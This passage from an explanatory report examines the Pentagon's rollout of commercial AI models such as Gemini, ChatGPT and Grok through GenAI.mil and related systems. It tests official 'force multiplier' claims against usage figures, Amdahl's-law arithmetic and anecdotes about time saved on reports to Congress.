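# Commercial frontier AI in the US military: the "force multiplier" claim, its evidence and the risks of overreliance

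## What are these AI tools, and how did they reach the US military?

The US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Nearly all of its about three million soldiers, civilians and contractors have had access at work since 9 December 2025 to GenAI.mil, an internal web portal for commercial AI models. The portal opened with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI developed. Commercial models also run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and some are built into the software that military staffs use to follow a war and find targets. Officials call the tools a "force multiplier", meaning something that lets a force achieve more than its numbers alone would allow.

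All of these are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Nobody originally designed them for armies. Their strengths and typical mistakes come from how they produce text, which is the same for military and civilian users.

### How a model writes, and why it can be fluent and wrong

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers cut a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet, into small pieces called tokens (a token is a short word or a part of a longer one). They feed the program stretch after stretch of this text and have it guess the next token. After each guess, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that the right token becomes a little more likely next time. What comes out is an estimate of how probable each token is, given everything before it. The probability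 of a whole passage is then a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the upright bar reads "given".

The model uses the same calculation to write. The user types a request, called the "prompt". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. A two-page memo takes a thousand or more of these steps. Companies also train their models to follow instructions, by having people or automatic graders score whole answers and adjusting the model towards the kind that scores well. Newer models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps a good deal with code, mathematics and multi-step problems.

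The basic procedure has no step that checks a finished sentence against the facts. Suppose a captain asks which regulation governs the storage of lithium batteries on a base. The training text held thousands of regulation numbers, so the model can easily predict a number in the right format. If the correct number was rare in that text, or missing, the one the model rates most likely may belong to another regulation or to none. A false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. It is written as competently as a correct answer, so readers can't rely on clumsy writing to warn them, as they might with a colleague who is out of their depth.

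The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described generative AI systems in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) as "not cognitive" and lacking human judgment. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but they still generate text the same way.

### What document search, deep research and agents add

The usual remedy is to let the model look things up, a technique called retrieval. Software splits a library of documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the prompt, so the model relies less on what it learned in training. When it launched GenAI.mil, the War Department (2025) advertised retrieval for Gemini along with a link to Google Search, and said that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". A reduction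 is plausible, but the department gave no error rates, with or without the search, to show how large it is.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. The search may return a superseded version of a rule or miss an exception in a second document, and the model will then write a fluent answer from outdated or incomplete text. One example of a retrieval tool is GAMECHANGER, which the Pentagon uses to search its own policies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads AI adoption in the Pentagon, scheduled the tool's move into GenAI.mil for 26 June 2026 (CDAO, 2026). Users who ask about a policy there can check the answer against the official text, but this only helps if they do so.

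Deep research repeats retrieval over many rounds. The model breaks a question into smaller ones, searches, reads the results, searches again for what is still missing, and after several minutes writes a report with citations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed it first among the portal's uses in a launch-day video, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*. The citations make the report easier to check, but it can still be wrong, because a real source may not support the sentence that cites it.

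An agent can also take actions. The model can output a command, such as opening a file or running a query, which other software carries out. That software feeds the result back into the prompt, and the loop repeats until the task is done. A mistake in one step can carry into later ones. If each step had a 98% chance of being correct, and errors were independent and uncorrected, a ten-step task would finish without error only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real agents correct some of their own errors, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a small error rate can matter more in an agent than in a chat window.

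Google brought agents to GenAI.mil with Agent Designer, which lets staff build their own assistants without programming. Kelly (2026) announced the feature in *Gemini for Government* on 10 March 2026. The examples in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* are more or less office chores: generating after-action reports, turning images into memos, and analyzing financial data. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to a Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

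It is less clear how much those agents do by themselves. Six months after the launch, an official with access to the portal complained that "I can't build agents" there and that the tool was not available inside an email inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, DefenseScoop). Taken literally, the first complaint contradicts the existence of Agent Designer. The official probably meant programs that connect to other systems and act in them, because the official also said that the portal had no programming interface. If so, many of the 103,000 agents may be closer to saved instructions with some documents attached.

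### Three settings that public statements run together

The first setting is unclassified office work on GenAI.mil. The portal may handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which law or policy still protects from open release. Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the Pentagon's security grade for cloud services that store and process CUI, and the highest one for unclassified data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that, according to a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, the vast majority of military work is unclassified, and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

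To reach that grade, the companies and the Pentagon run the models apart from the public versions. A former defense official called the preparation "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI keeps the data inside that environment and does not train its models on it, and Google has promised not to train its public models on it. These measures concern who can reach the data. IL5 accreditation does not show whether the models' answers are right, although the War Department's launch phrase, "secure for operational use", could easily lead a user to think it does.

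Classified networks are the second setting. They are graded Impact Level 6, which covers information up to the secret level according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), or Impact Level 7, which is above it. On 1 May 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on both. It named eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (Some press accounts counted seven, without Oracle.) Some of these companies build frontier models, while others mainly supply the chips and data centers that models run on. The agreements were promises to deploy, and the Pentagon did not list which model would do what. As evidence that the push was working, it cited the number of people who had used GenAI.mil. The popularity of that unclassified office portal is very weak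 evidence of how a model performs on secret intelligence.

The third setting is operational software with a language model built in. The main example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence, finding targets and managing operations, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it organises information or recommends options while a person keeps the formal decision. The language model is only one component, so its output may appear as a summary or suggestion among maps and sensor data, with less to remind the user that a language model wrote it.

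Some statements about these tools look contradictory unless readers distinguish the settings in which they are used. In late August 2026, officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want the GenAI.mil models used in combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power. Less than two weeks later, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok even faster, as Vincent reported. These statements can both be true because the first concerned a portal and the second a separate deployment of the same product family, so an official who mentions only "ChatGPT" could mean either.

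The public record up to early December 2026 gives this picture of what runs where:

| Setting | Information it may handle | Commercial models | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Unclassified, including CUI (IL5) | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Vincent |
| Classified networks | Secret and above (IL6 and IL7) | Eight companies under agreement; no public list of models in use | War Department |
| Maven Smart System | Classified | ChatGPT and Grok, after the removal of Anthropic's Claude | Vincent |

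The Pentagon presents the choice of models on the portal as a benefit in itself. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez wrote for the Pentagon's news service that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". These opinions are useful, but less so than those of three people who worked separately, because the companies train their models on overlapping text. Where that text is wrong or incomplete, the models may well make the same mistake.

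### From home-built chatbots to commercial models

The armed services had started building their own AI tools before GenAI.mil. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet, and the Army built a counterpart called CamoGPT. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* points out that AI platforms already existed at several classification levels when GenAI.mil appeared. This affects any claim about gains, because in some offices the alternative to Gemini was an older chatbot rather than no AI tool at all.

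Commercial contracts followed in 2025. By December, CDAO held agreements with four frontier companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, though the amount actually spent could be lower.

GenAI.mil launched abruptly on 9 December, when a pop-up appeared on work computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing DefenseScoop, reports that people in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. By February 2026 all five of the Pentagon's services had adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred platform for generative AI, according to JTNC, a military networking office.

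The other models took longer than officials had said. The Pentagon had promised Grok for early 2026. It announced ChatGPT on 9 February, and in June an OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July. Both became available on 31 August. Claude, which officials had also promised at the launch, was never added because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. So Gemini was the only frontier model on the portal for nearly nine months, and anything users or officials reported about GenAI.mil in that time is evidence about Gemini in particular.

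The dispute forced a faster change in classified work. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and all of the Maven work months earlier. He said that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, which seems fair. Because the model inside Maven changed during 2026, results from testing the system with Claude would not necessarily apply to the system with ChatGPT or Grok.

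CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The change was in name only and doesn't reflect a technical milestone. Most documents about the office still use the old name.

Other armed forces are also moving to adopt AI. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority, and the security firm Recorded Future, in *Artificial Eyes* (2025), judged that China's military was adapting both Chinese and foreign language models for intelligence work. But most of the published evidence on what such tools achieve in military use is American.

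## What do leaders promise, and what does "force multiplier" mean?

When GenAI.mil opened, Pentagon leaders promised quicker paperwork and a deadlier military, often in the same statement. Fox Business' *Pentagon launches military AI platform powered by Google Gemini for defense operations* quotes Hegseth's launch-day video, in which he said the models could "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery". He then promised to keep fielding technology "to make our fighting force more lethal than ever before". The War Department announced "a new era of operational dominance", with frontier AI in every warfighter's hands "as a force multiplier".

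Emil Michael also said "It's a force multiplier" at a conference that day, according to DefenseScoop. He supported the claim with civilian experience, saying people had seen as consumers that AI "can change the way you do things". He named organizational, intelligence and warfighting work as the main uses, although a portal limited to unclassified information could do little for intelligence or warfighting.

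Hegseth also emailed the whole workforce. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reported that he listed writing documents, asking questions, research and formatting as uses for the tool, and told everyone to start using it immediately. "By mastering this tool, we will outpace our adversaries," he wrote. At a later event he went further and called AI "a lethality multiplier".

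### Office work and the soldier's day

Hegseth had talked about the future of killing people, but the uses he named were spreadsheets and videos. *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, from the technology site 404 Media, dismissed them as "office work, basically." That fairly describes most of the list, except for analyzing imagery, which in a military is often intelligence work. But office work can still matter to a fighting force if it takes up time that soldiers need for something else.

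Supporters of the portal make this argument. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, quoted Jonathan Hudgins as saying that a soldier's eight- or twelve-hour day has to include both administrative tasks and "the thing that they are meant to do as a warfighter".

Decent evidence for the problem predates GenAI.mil. Army Times' *Army company leader workload is unsustainable* (2019) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, of the officers and sergeants who lead Army companies, units of very roughly a hundred soldiers. They worked 12.5 hours a day on average and spent less than a third of that time directly on training or readiness. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a company usually has three to four dozen reports to complete each month, which can take its command team the equivalent of a week. The burden is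 also growing at the top. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites GAO data showing that the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

The constraint is real, but a language model may not be the best way to relieve it. Cancelling a monthly report that nobody reads saves all the time spent on it, while a model that drafts it three times faster saves at most two-thirds of that time. The case for AI is stronger for documents that somebody needs.

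### The doctrinal definition

*JP 1-02* (2002), an edition of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, defines a "force multiplier" as a capability that, when a combat force adds and uses it, "significantly increases the combat potential of that force" and so makes the mission more likely to succeed. The entry came from a manual on special operations. A common example in that field is a small team of advisers who train a much larger local force.

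An office tool can't easily meet this definition. If a tool halves the time a personnel office takes to process leave requests, the office becomes more efficient. But the tool is a force multiplier in the doctrinal sense only if the saved hours reach a combat unit, for example as extra training, and improve its chances of success.

The definition is also loose because it sets no number for "significantly". The blog The Navalist complained that people now use "force multiplier" for anything that raises the chance of success by any factor above one. Additional troops would then count too, the blog argued, which defeats the purpose of the term. A tool that raised a mission's chance of success from 60% to 61% would also qualify, with a multiplier of about 1.02.

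By 2021, the term had dropped out of the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms*, which goes straight from "force module" to "force planning". This may be because it leaves out terms that ordinary dictionaries define well enough. Hegseth and Michael may therefore have meant only the everyday sense, something like "this will help a lot", which would make the phrase closer to a slogan than to a finding.

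### Four claims that need different evidence

Official praise for the tools mixes four claims: people use them, the tools save time, the work they produce is as good or better, and the force wins more. Each could be true while the next is false. A clerk may log in daily and save no time, an analyst may save an hour but hand in a worse report, and a headquarters may write excellent reports faster but spend the saved time on work that doesn't help the force win.

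| Claim | Official example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People use the tools | 1.4 million users by May 2026 | Records of how many people use them, how often and for what |
| The tools save time | Tasks cut "from months to days" | Hours spent on the same task with and without the tool, including checking and corrections |
| The work is as good or better | Google Search to "ensure outputs are reliable" | Error counts, and experts who grade both versions without knowing which is which |
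| The force wins more | "We will outpace our adversaries" | Exercises or operations that compare similar units with and without the tool |

Officials often cite evidence that AI is being used and then draw conclusions about time saved or combat. Michael did this before a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), he described his mandate as delivering "tangible, decisive, and battlefield-ready technology". His first example of quick progress was that 1.4 million of the Pentagon's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, compared with 80,000 users of AI tools before. Adoption was fast, but the figure includes anyone who tried the portal once, and it does not show whether the technology is decisive in battle.

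The War Department made even broader claims in its May 2026 announcement on classified networks. Besides citing the number of users, it said that staff were "cutting many tasks from months to days" and promised that the new agreements would strengthen "decision superiority", meaning the ability to make better and faster decisions than an enemy. It gave no figures to support the other two claims. The department did not name the tasks or explain whether "months" meant months of labor or calendar months spent mostly waiting. The difference is large, as the arithmetic below shows.

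A month after the portal's launch, Jake Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, called it "game-changing" and cited more than 800,000 users, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On the day Grok reached the portal, the Pentagon announced that Grok provides "immediate productivity gains", in Lopez's paraphrase. Nobody could have measured gains from Grok on GenAI.mil by then, so the claim was at best a forecast based on results elsewhere.

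Academic writers can use the term just as loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the National Defense University, describes AI leadership as "an internal force multiplier" and gives no measurement either.

The quality of the work gets the least attention. Rogelberg wrote in June that "the jury is out" on whether it is any good. Doubters have mostly offered impressions too. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, wrote nine months after the launch that if a revolution in white-collar automation is brewing, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". This deserves about as much weight as "game-changing", since each is one person's impression.

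The claim about winning is harder to establish because military advantage is relative. If AI raises staff output by 15% for both the US and an opponent, the ratio between them doesn't change. The US outpaces an adversary only if it gains more, and we can't tell whether it does from the number of American users. But if only the opponent gained 15%, the US would be worse off, which is probably the best reason for the Pentagon's hurry.

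### The arithmetic of a multiplier

A multiplier is a ratio, so it needs two measurements:

M = output with the tool ÷ output without the tool

Both output figures must come from the same number of people, working the same hours and producing work of the same quality. Otherwise the ratio also reflects other changes. An office that doubles its output after doubling its staff has a multiplier of 1. If an office doubles its output by letting more errors through, its multiplier is unknown until someone counts the errors.

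Suppose a headquarters spends 20% of its staff time on documents, and a model makes that part three times faster. The other 80% of the work takes as long as before. The documents now need 20% ÷ 3, or about 6.7%, of the old total, so the staff can finish all its old work in 86.7% of the time. If it fills the spare hours with more of the same mix of work, its total output rises by a factor of

M = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/3) ≈ 1.15

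More generally, if p is the share of time that the tool affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

M = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If the model wrote every document instantly, p/s would fall to zero and the headquarters in the example would reach 1/0.8 = 1.25. That is the most a better model could achieve while the other 80% stays the same.

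| Share of time spent on documents | 3 times faster | 40 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.67 |

The middle column matches the most striking official example, Michael's statement that AI can complete a 200-hour congressional report in five hours. Even a 40-fold speed-up barely changes the total for an office that spends 5% of its time on such reports. Readers can't judge what a big saving on one task means for a force without knowing how much of the force's time that task took, and officials rarely give this number.

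The speed-up also has to account for the time people spend checking the model's output. Lopez noted at the launch that GenAI.mil carries a reminder to double-check everything it produces. In a 40-hour week, the 20% share is eight hours of document work, which the model cuts to two hours and 40 minutes. If careful checking then adds two hours, the work is only about 1.7 times faster and the multiplier falls from 1.15 to 1.09. The calculation should also include preparation time. According to a commentary in DefenseScoop, GenAI.mil could draw only on public sources and uploaded files, and not on SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. Somebody has to find and upload those files.

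A multiplier of 1.15 would still be well worth having, since it would be like adding about 30 people to a headquarters of 200. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a report from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, estimated potential productivity gains of up to 17% across military and civilian functions. In the formula, a 17% gain would result if about 22% of all work became three times faster. The figure is an upper estimate of what might be possible, not a measurement of what GenAI.mil has done.

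In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) warn the Army against both underusing generative AI and believing oversold claims about it. Both concerns seem justified, because a 15% gain is too large to ignore but far short of "operational dominance".

### What could beat the ceiling

The ceiling of 1.25 applies to total output when the mix of work stays the same. Supporters of the tools could fairly cite any of several ways around it.

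One option is to put all the saved time into whatever is scarcest. Suppose a company commander works 12.5 hours a day and spends a third of that time on training and a fifth on reports. If the reports become three times faster, the commander gains an hour and 40 minutes a day. Training time could then rise from about four hours and ten minutes to five hours and 50 minutes, an increase of 40%, which is much more than 15%. This is the best version of the argument about administrative burden, but it assumes that the model speeds up the whole job of reporting, including gathering information, review and validation, and that the Army doesn't fill the free time with new reports. The commander might also use the time to go home earlier, which may be good for the unit too after such a long day.

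Another way is to remove a bottleneck, a step that holds up everyone else. Three officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division described such a case for the Modern War Institute. During a training rotation, their staff planned with AI tools and wrote three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below them. With 72 hours before an attack, a brigade should finish within 24. An order that arrives on time lets several battalions prepare properly, so the benefit may be far greater than the hours the brigade staff saved. The officers emphasized the speed less than the "cognitive time" it gave the commander and staff to think. They judged that they planned much faster than most brigades, but a staff's account of its own performance is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar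 brigade that planned without AI.

Bottlenecks can also limit how much time the tools save. Imagine a policy paper that takes two days to write and then spends 18 days in review. Writing it three times faster only cuts the total from 20 days to about 18.7, because the review still takes 18 days. If everyone writes faster, the review queue may even grow. In January 2026 Hegseth complained about staffing and committee cycles that last "months and years" (War Department's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). A chatbot that helps people write can't do much to shorten those. If some tasks really did go from months to days on the calendar, somebody probably also removed a queue, in which case the tool should get only part of the credit.

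The formula also fails for work that nobody did before. Suppose a logistics office has ten years of maintenance reports that it never had the staff to read, and a model now summarizes them all. The output without the tool was zero, so the ratio is undefined. The summaries could reveal a faulty part that has been grounding helicopters, or they could go unread. Measuring their value requires looking at what people did with them, such as how many faults they found and fixed.

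Finally, an organisation can redesign the work instead of speeding up one part of it. Hegseth seems to agree that large gains would come from this. In the same speech he said that the military won't win "by sprinkling AI onto old tactics like digital pixie dust" and has to find new ways of fighting. In the formula, the remaining 80% would have to change too, which may well happen but is a separate project from giving three million people a chatbot.

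### What the strategy memo asks the Pentagon to measure

Hegseth issued a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The memo's goal is an "AI-first" warfighting force. He ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months.

The three warfighting projects are Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways to fight with and against AI; Agent Network, which builds AI agents for battle management and decisions; and Ender's Foundry, which works on simulation. The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant, which concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil is in the remaining group, "Enterprise", with a project to bring agents into office workflows. So the Pentagon's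 strategy groups the portal with office work, much as 404 Media did.

Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to manage adoption rates and cycle time as "decisive variables". Adoption rates measure how widely the tools are used. Cycle time is how long a process takes from start to finish, and it could be good evidence that the tools save time if someone recorded how long the process took without them. He also ordered CDAO to measure "deployment velocity" and to have the newest models in service within 30 days of public release. Both track how quickly the Pentagon supplies the tools, a step that comes before anything the four claims describe.

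The memo covers quality in less detail. CDAO was to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and Hegseth said in his speech that he would judge models by whether they are "factually accurate" and "mission relevant". Such benchmarks test a model's answers. They don't measure how many errors remain in a report after an officer has edited it, and the memo doesn't require anyone to measure that.

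The most promising item is an order to CDAO to establish "AI system usage and mission impact metrics". Mission impact is close to what the doctrinal definition requires, but Hegseth did not define it or give a baseline or example. The Pentagon is to decide future funding "principally" on these metrics, which gives managers a reason to push up whichever number is easiest to raise. Usage is easy to count every month, while an effect on missions could take a year to show. Hegseth had also told all staff to use the portal daily, so the number of users partly measures compliance with that order.

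He wants to put tools in users' hands, collect feedback "within days not years" and correct mistakes quickly. There is a reasonable case for this, because new models arrive every month or so and a two-year trial would end up evaluating software that nobody still uses. Annett and Giordano see a danger in the same hurry, because competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for deep evaluation. Testers could address both concerns by repeating a fixed set of real staff tasks with each new model and comparing the results with the same work done by hand. This would cost little compared with the models.

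Testing whether the force wins more is harder, but the military could do it in the quarterly "force on force" combat labs that Hegseth announced, in which units fight each other in experiments. A unit with the tools could face a similar unit without them, and then the two could swap. But in the memo, Hegseth also ordered a funding review for any exercise that does "not meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise with AI on only one side should pass that review, but a cautious commander will probably give it to both sides, which would leave no baseline for comparison.

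## What evidence has the Pentagon given?

Most of the numbers the Pentagon has released about GenAI.mil are counts of users. Officials have said less about how much time the portal saves, and their evidence for that is usually anecdotal. They have said even less about the quality of the work.

### How many people use the portal

Officials often compare today's use with an earlier figure of 80,000 AI users, but they disagree about when that figure applied. Emil Michael, speaking at a think tank on 12 June 2026, dated it to December 2025, just before the launch (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary in Michael's office, dated it to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

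More people probably started using NIPRGPT and CamoGPT in the eleven months between those dates. If Mazol is right, they had more than 80,000 users just before the launch, and the 1,775% increase in Rogelberg's headline is too large. Other accounts also misreported the figure. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gave 80,000 as the portal's own total at launch and said that adding Gemini later turned things around, though Gemini was available from the first day.

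The portal passed a million unique users in just over a month, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, the deputy assistant secretary who had called the portal "game-changing", put the total at more than 1.2 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

At the June event Michael went further and said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web reported 1.5 million daily users. His figure was almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the portal. He had told the Senate in May that 1.4 million people had used it, and two weeks after his speech CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million "have used" it. In September Mazol said there were about half a million "power users", who seem to use generative AI nearly every day.

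The number of prompts supports the same conclusion. AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored article, gives Hegseth's June figures of more than 1.3 million unique users and 77 million prompts. That is about 59 prompts per person in six months, or one every two working days. Use was growing, so this average understates the rate in June. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) put the total at 57 million on 22 May. If the next 20 million took four weeks, staff typed about a million prompts per working day, which is less than one for each of Michael's daily users. Even if they took only two weeks, those users averaged barely more than one prompt a day.

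The latest figures conflict as well. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million on 2 July, and Mazol still gave 1.7 million on 22 September. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the 2 million figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of people who used the portal in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have repeated the July total after ChatGPT and Grok had attracted new users, or the weekly figure may count some people more than once, perhaps once for each model.

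| Date | Number | Original wording | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| January or December 2025 | 80,000 | people "using generative AI"; "users" | Harper; Hudson Institute |
| Early 2026 | 1 million | "unique users" | Air Force Life Cycle Management Center |
| April 2026 | 1.2 million | "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | "users" | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | people "using AI every day" | Hudson Institute |
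| 26 June | 1.6 million | personnel who "have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | "users" | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | people who "have used GenAI.mil" | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | "power users" | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | "users in one week" | Graham |

Michael put the workforce at 3.5 million people and Mazol put it at 3 million, so 1.5 million users are either 43% or 50% of the workforce. By Mazol's figures, about one person in six uses the tools nearly every day.

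### Why ordered use is weak evidence of benefit

Hegseth told everyone to use the tools daily. The Navy then made GenAI.mil its "mandated platform", DefenseScoop reported in February, and the Air Force decided to retire its old chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favor of the portal. Air Force staff who relied on NIPRGPT had to switch, so part of GenAI.mil's growth came from people who were already using AI. Glassman said in April that leaders were "cattle-driving, as we say, everything in GenAI.mil" and that staff were "pressurized to use it".

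Nearly everyone in a large organisation also uses its travel-booking software, but few would take that as proof that it saves time. Prompt counts are also flawed because they can rise when the answers are poor. A user who gets five bad answers before a good one may type six prompts instead of one.

Michael instead attributes the growth to people already knowing from their private lives what AI could do and only needing access at work. That is surely part of the explanation. But someone who only wants to satisfy a supervisor can log in once and leave, so the half a million power users, who come back almost every day for months, probably find the tool helpful for something. By May, staff had also uploaded over 6.9 million documents, about five per user, which suggests that many were working with their own files.

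But a tool can feel helpful without saving time overall, especially if someone else has to deal with its mistakes later. Glassman himself called the number of users "an interesting indicator" but said it was not his main concern. He wanted to see the efficiencies.

### Two reports to Congress

The most specific claim about saved time is Michael's example of a report that takes five hours instead of 200. In the transcript, he speaks as an imagined employee who has to report to Congress every year. The employee says, "Let me load all the papers onto it", and the tool drafts a report that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". Michael may have had a real case in mind, since he had just mentioned that his staff do case studies, but he did not name a report or an office, or say that anyone had recorded the hours. The Next Web nevertheless restated the example as work that "can now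 be completed in five hours".

The two numbers may not cover the same work. Five hours is the time to produce a draft. In military offices, "staffing" a paper often means sending it to other offices for comments and approval. If the 200 hours include that and the five hours don't, Michael compared the time for the whole process with the time for drafting alone.

He also did not say whether the five hours include checking. Let b be the hours the report takes by hand, d the hours of drafting with the model, and c the hours of checking and correcting that the draft still needs. The share of time saved is

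saving = 1 − (d + c) / b

If the draft needs no further checking, the saving is 1 − 5/200, or 97.5%. With 60 hours of checking, it falls to 1 − 65/200, or 67.5%. Checking could plausibly take that long, since tracing 300 factual statements to their sources at 12 minutes each would take an official 60 hours.

| Hours of checking added | Total hours | Time saved | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97.5% | 40 |
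| 60 | 65 | 67.5% | 3.1 |
| 120 | 125 | 37.5% | 1.6 |
| 195 | 200 | 0% | 1 |

A saving of 67.5% would still be excellent, but it also depends on the 200-hour figure. An office that writes the same report every year can usually reuse much of last year's text. If practised staff needed only 100 hours by hand, a total of 65 hours with the model would save 35%.

Congress required about 1,400 reports in 2020. If Michael's numbers held for that many reports every year, 195 hours per report would total 273,000 hours, the annual work of roughly 131 full-time employees in a Pentagon of about three million people. Reports to Congress are only a small part of the Pentagon's paperwork, so the total benefit of GenAI.mil could be far larger, but this example can't show that it is.

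Glassman's anecdote concerns a real report, although he didn't name it. The team had lost people but still owed it to Congress. Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later, he said, they told him that "this is the best report we've written in the past five years".

The team judged its own report, and was speaking to the boss who had told them to use the tool. Glassman did not mention a reader in Congress or an outside expert who agreed. He also did not say how long the report usually takes, how many hours the team spent on it that week, or whether anyone checked the facts. The team may have been right that it was their best-written report in years, because the models are best at writing clear prose, but it could still have contained more wrong figures than the previous four.

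The anecdote is more convincing as an account of a staff shortage. If the team had too few people to write any report, a decent one was a real improvement on apologizing to Congress. This is quite plausible, and it would make the portal valuable in many understaffed offices, though how valuable depends on whether the reports are accurate.

An office could easily test this by having subject experts count the errors in all five editions without knowing which one the model helped to write. Congress already has the earlier editions. Glassman instead offered his own experience, telling DefenseScoop that he had used the portal daily for five months and could not recall ever regretting it. But users who don't notice errors in the portal's output would have no reason to regret using it.

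### Agents and case studies

Officials also cite the number of agents that staff have built. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained figures showing that staff had used the 103,000 agents in more than 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 sessions per agent. A session is one user using one agent once. The weekly figure was about 180,000 sessions, or fewer than two per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so a large share of the others must have been almost unused. The weekly figure was also below the average of at least 220,000 since the launch, so some of the early enthusiasm had apparently faded.

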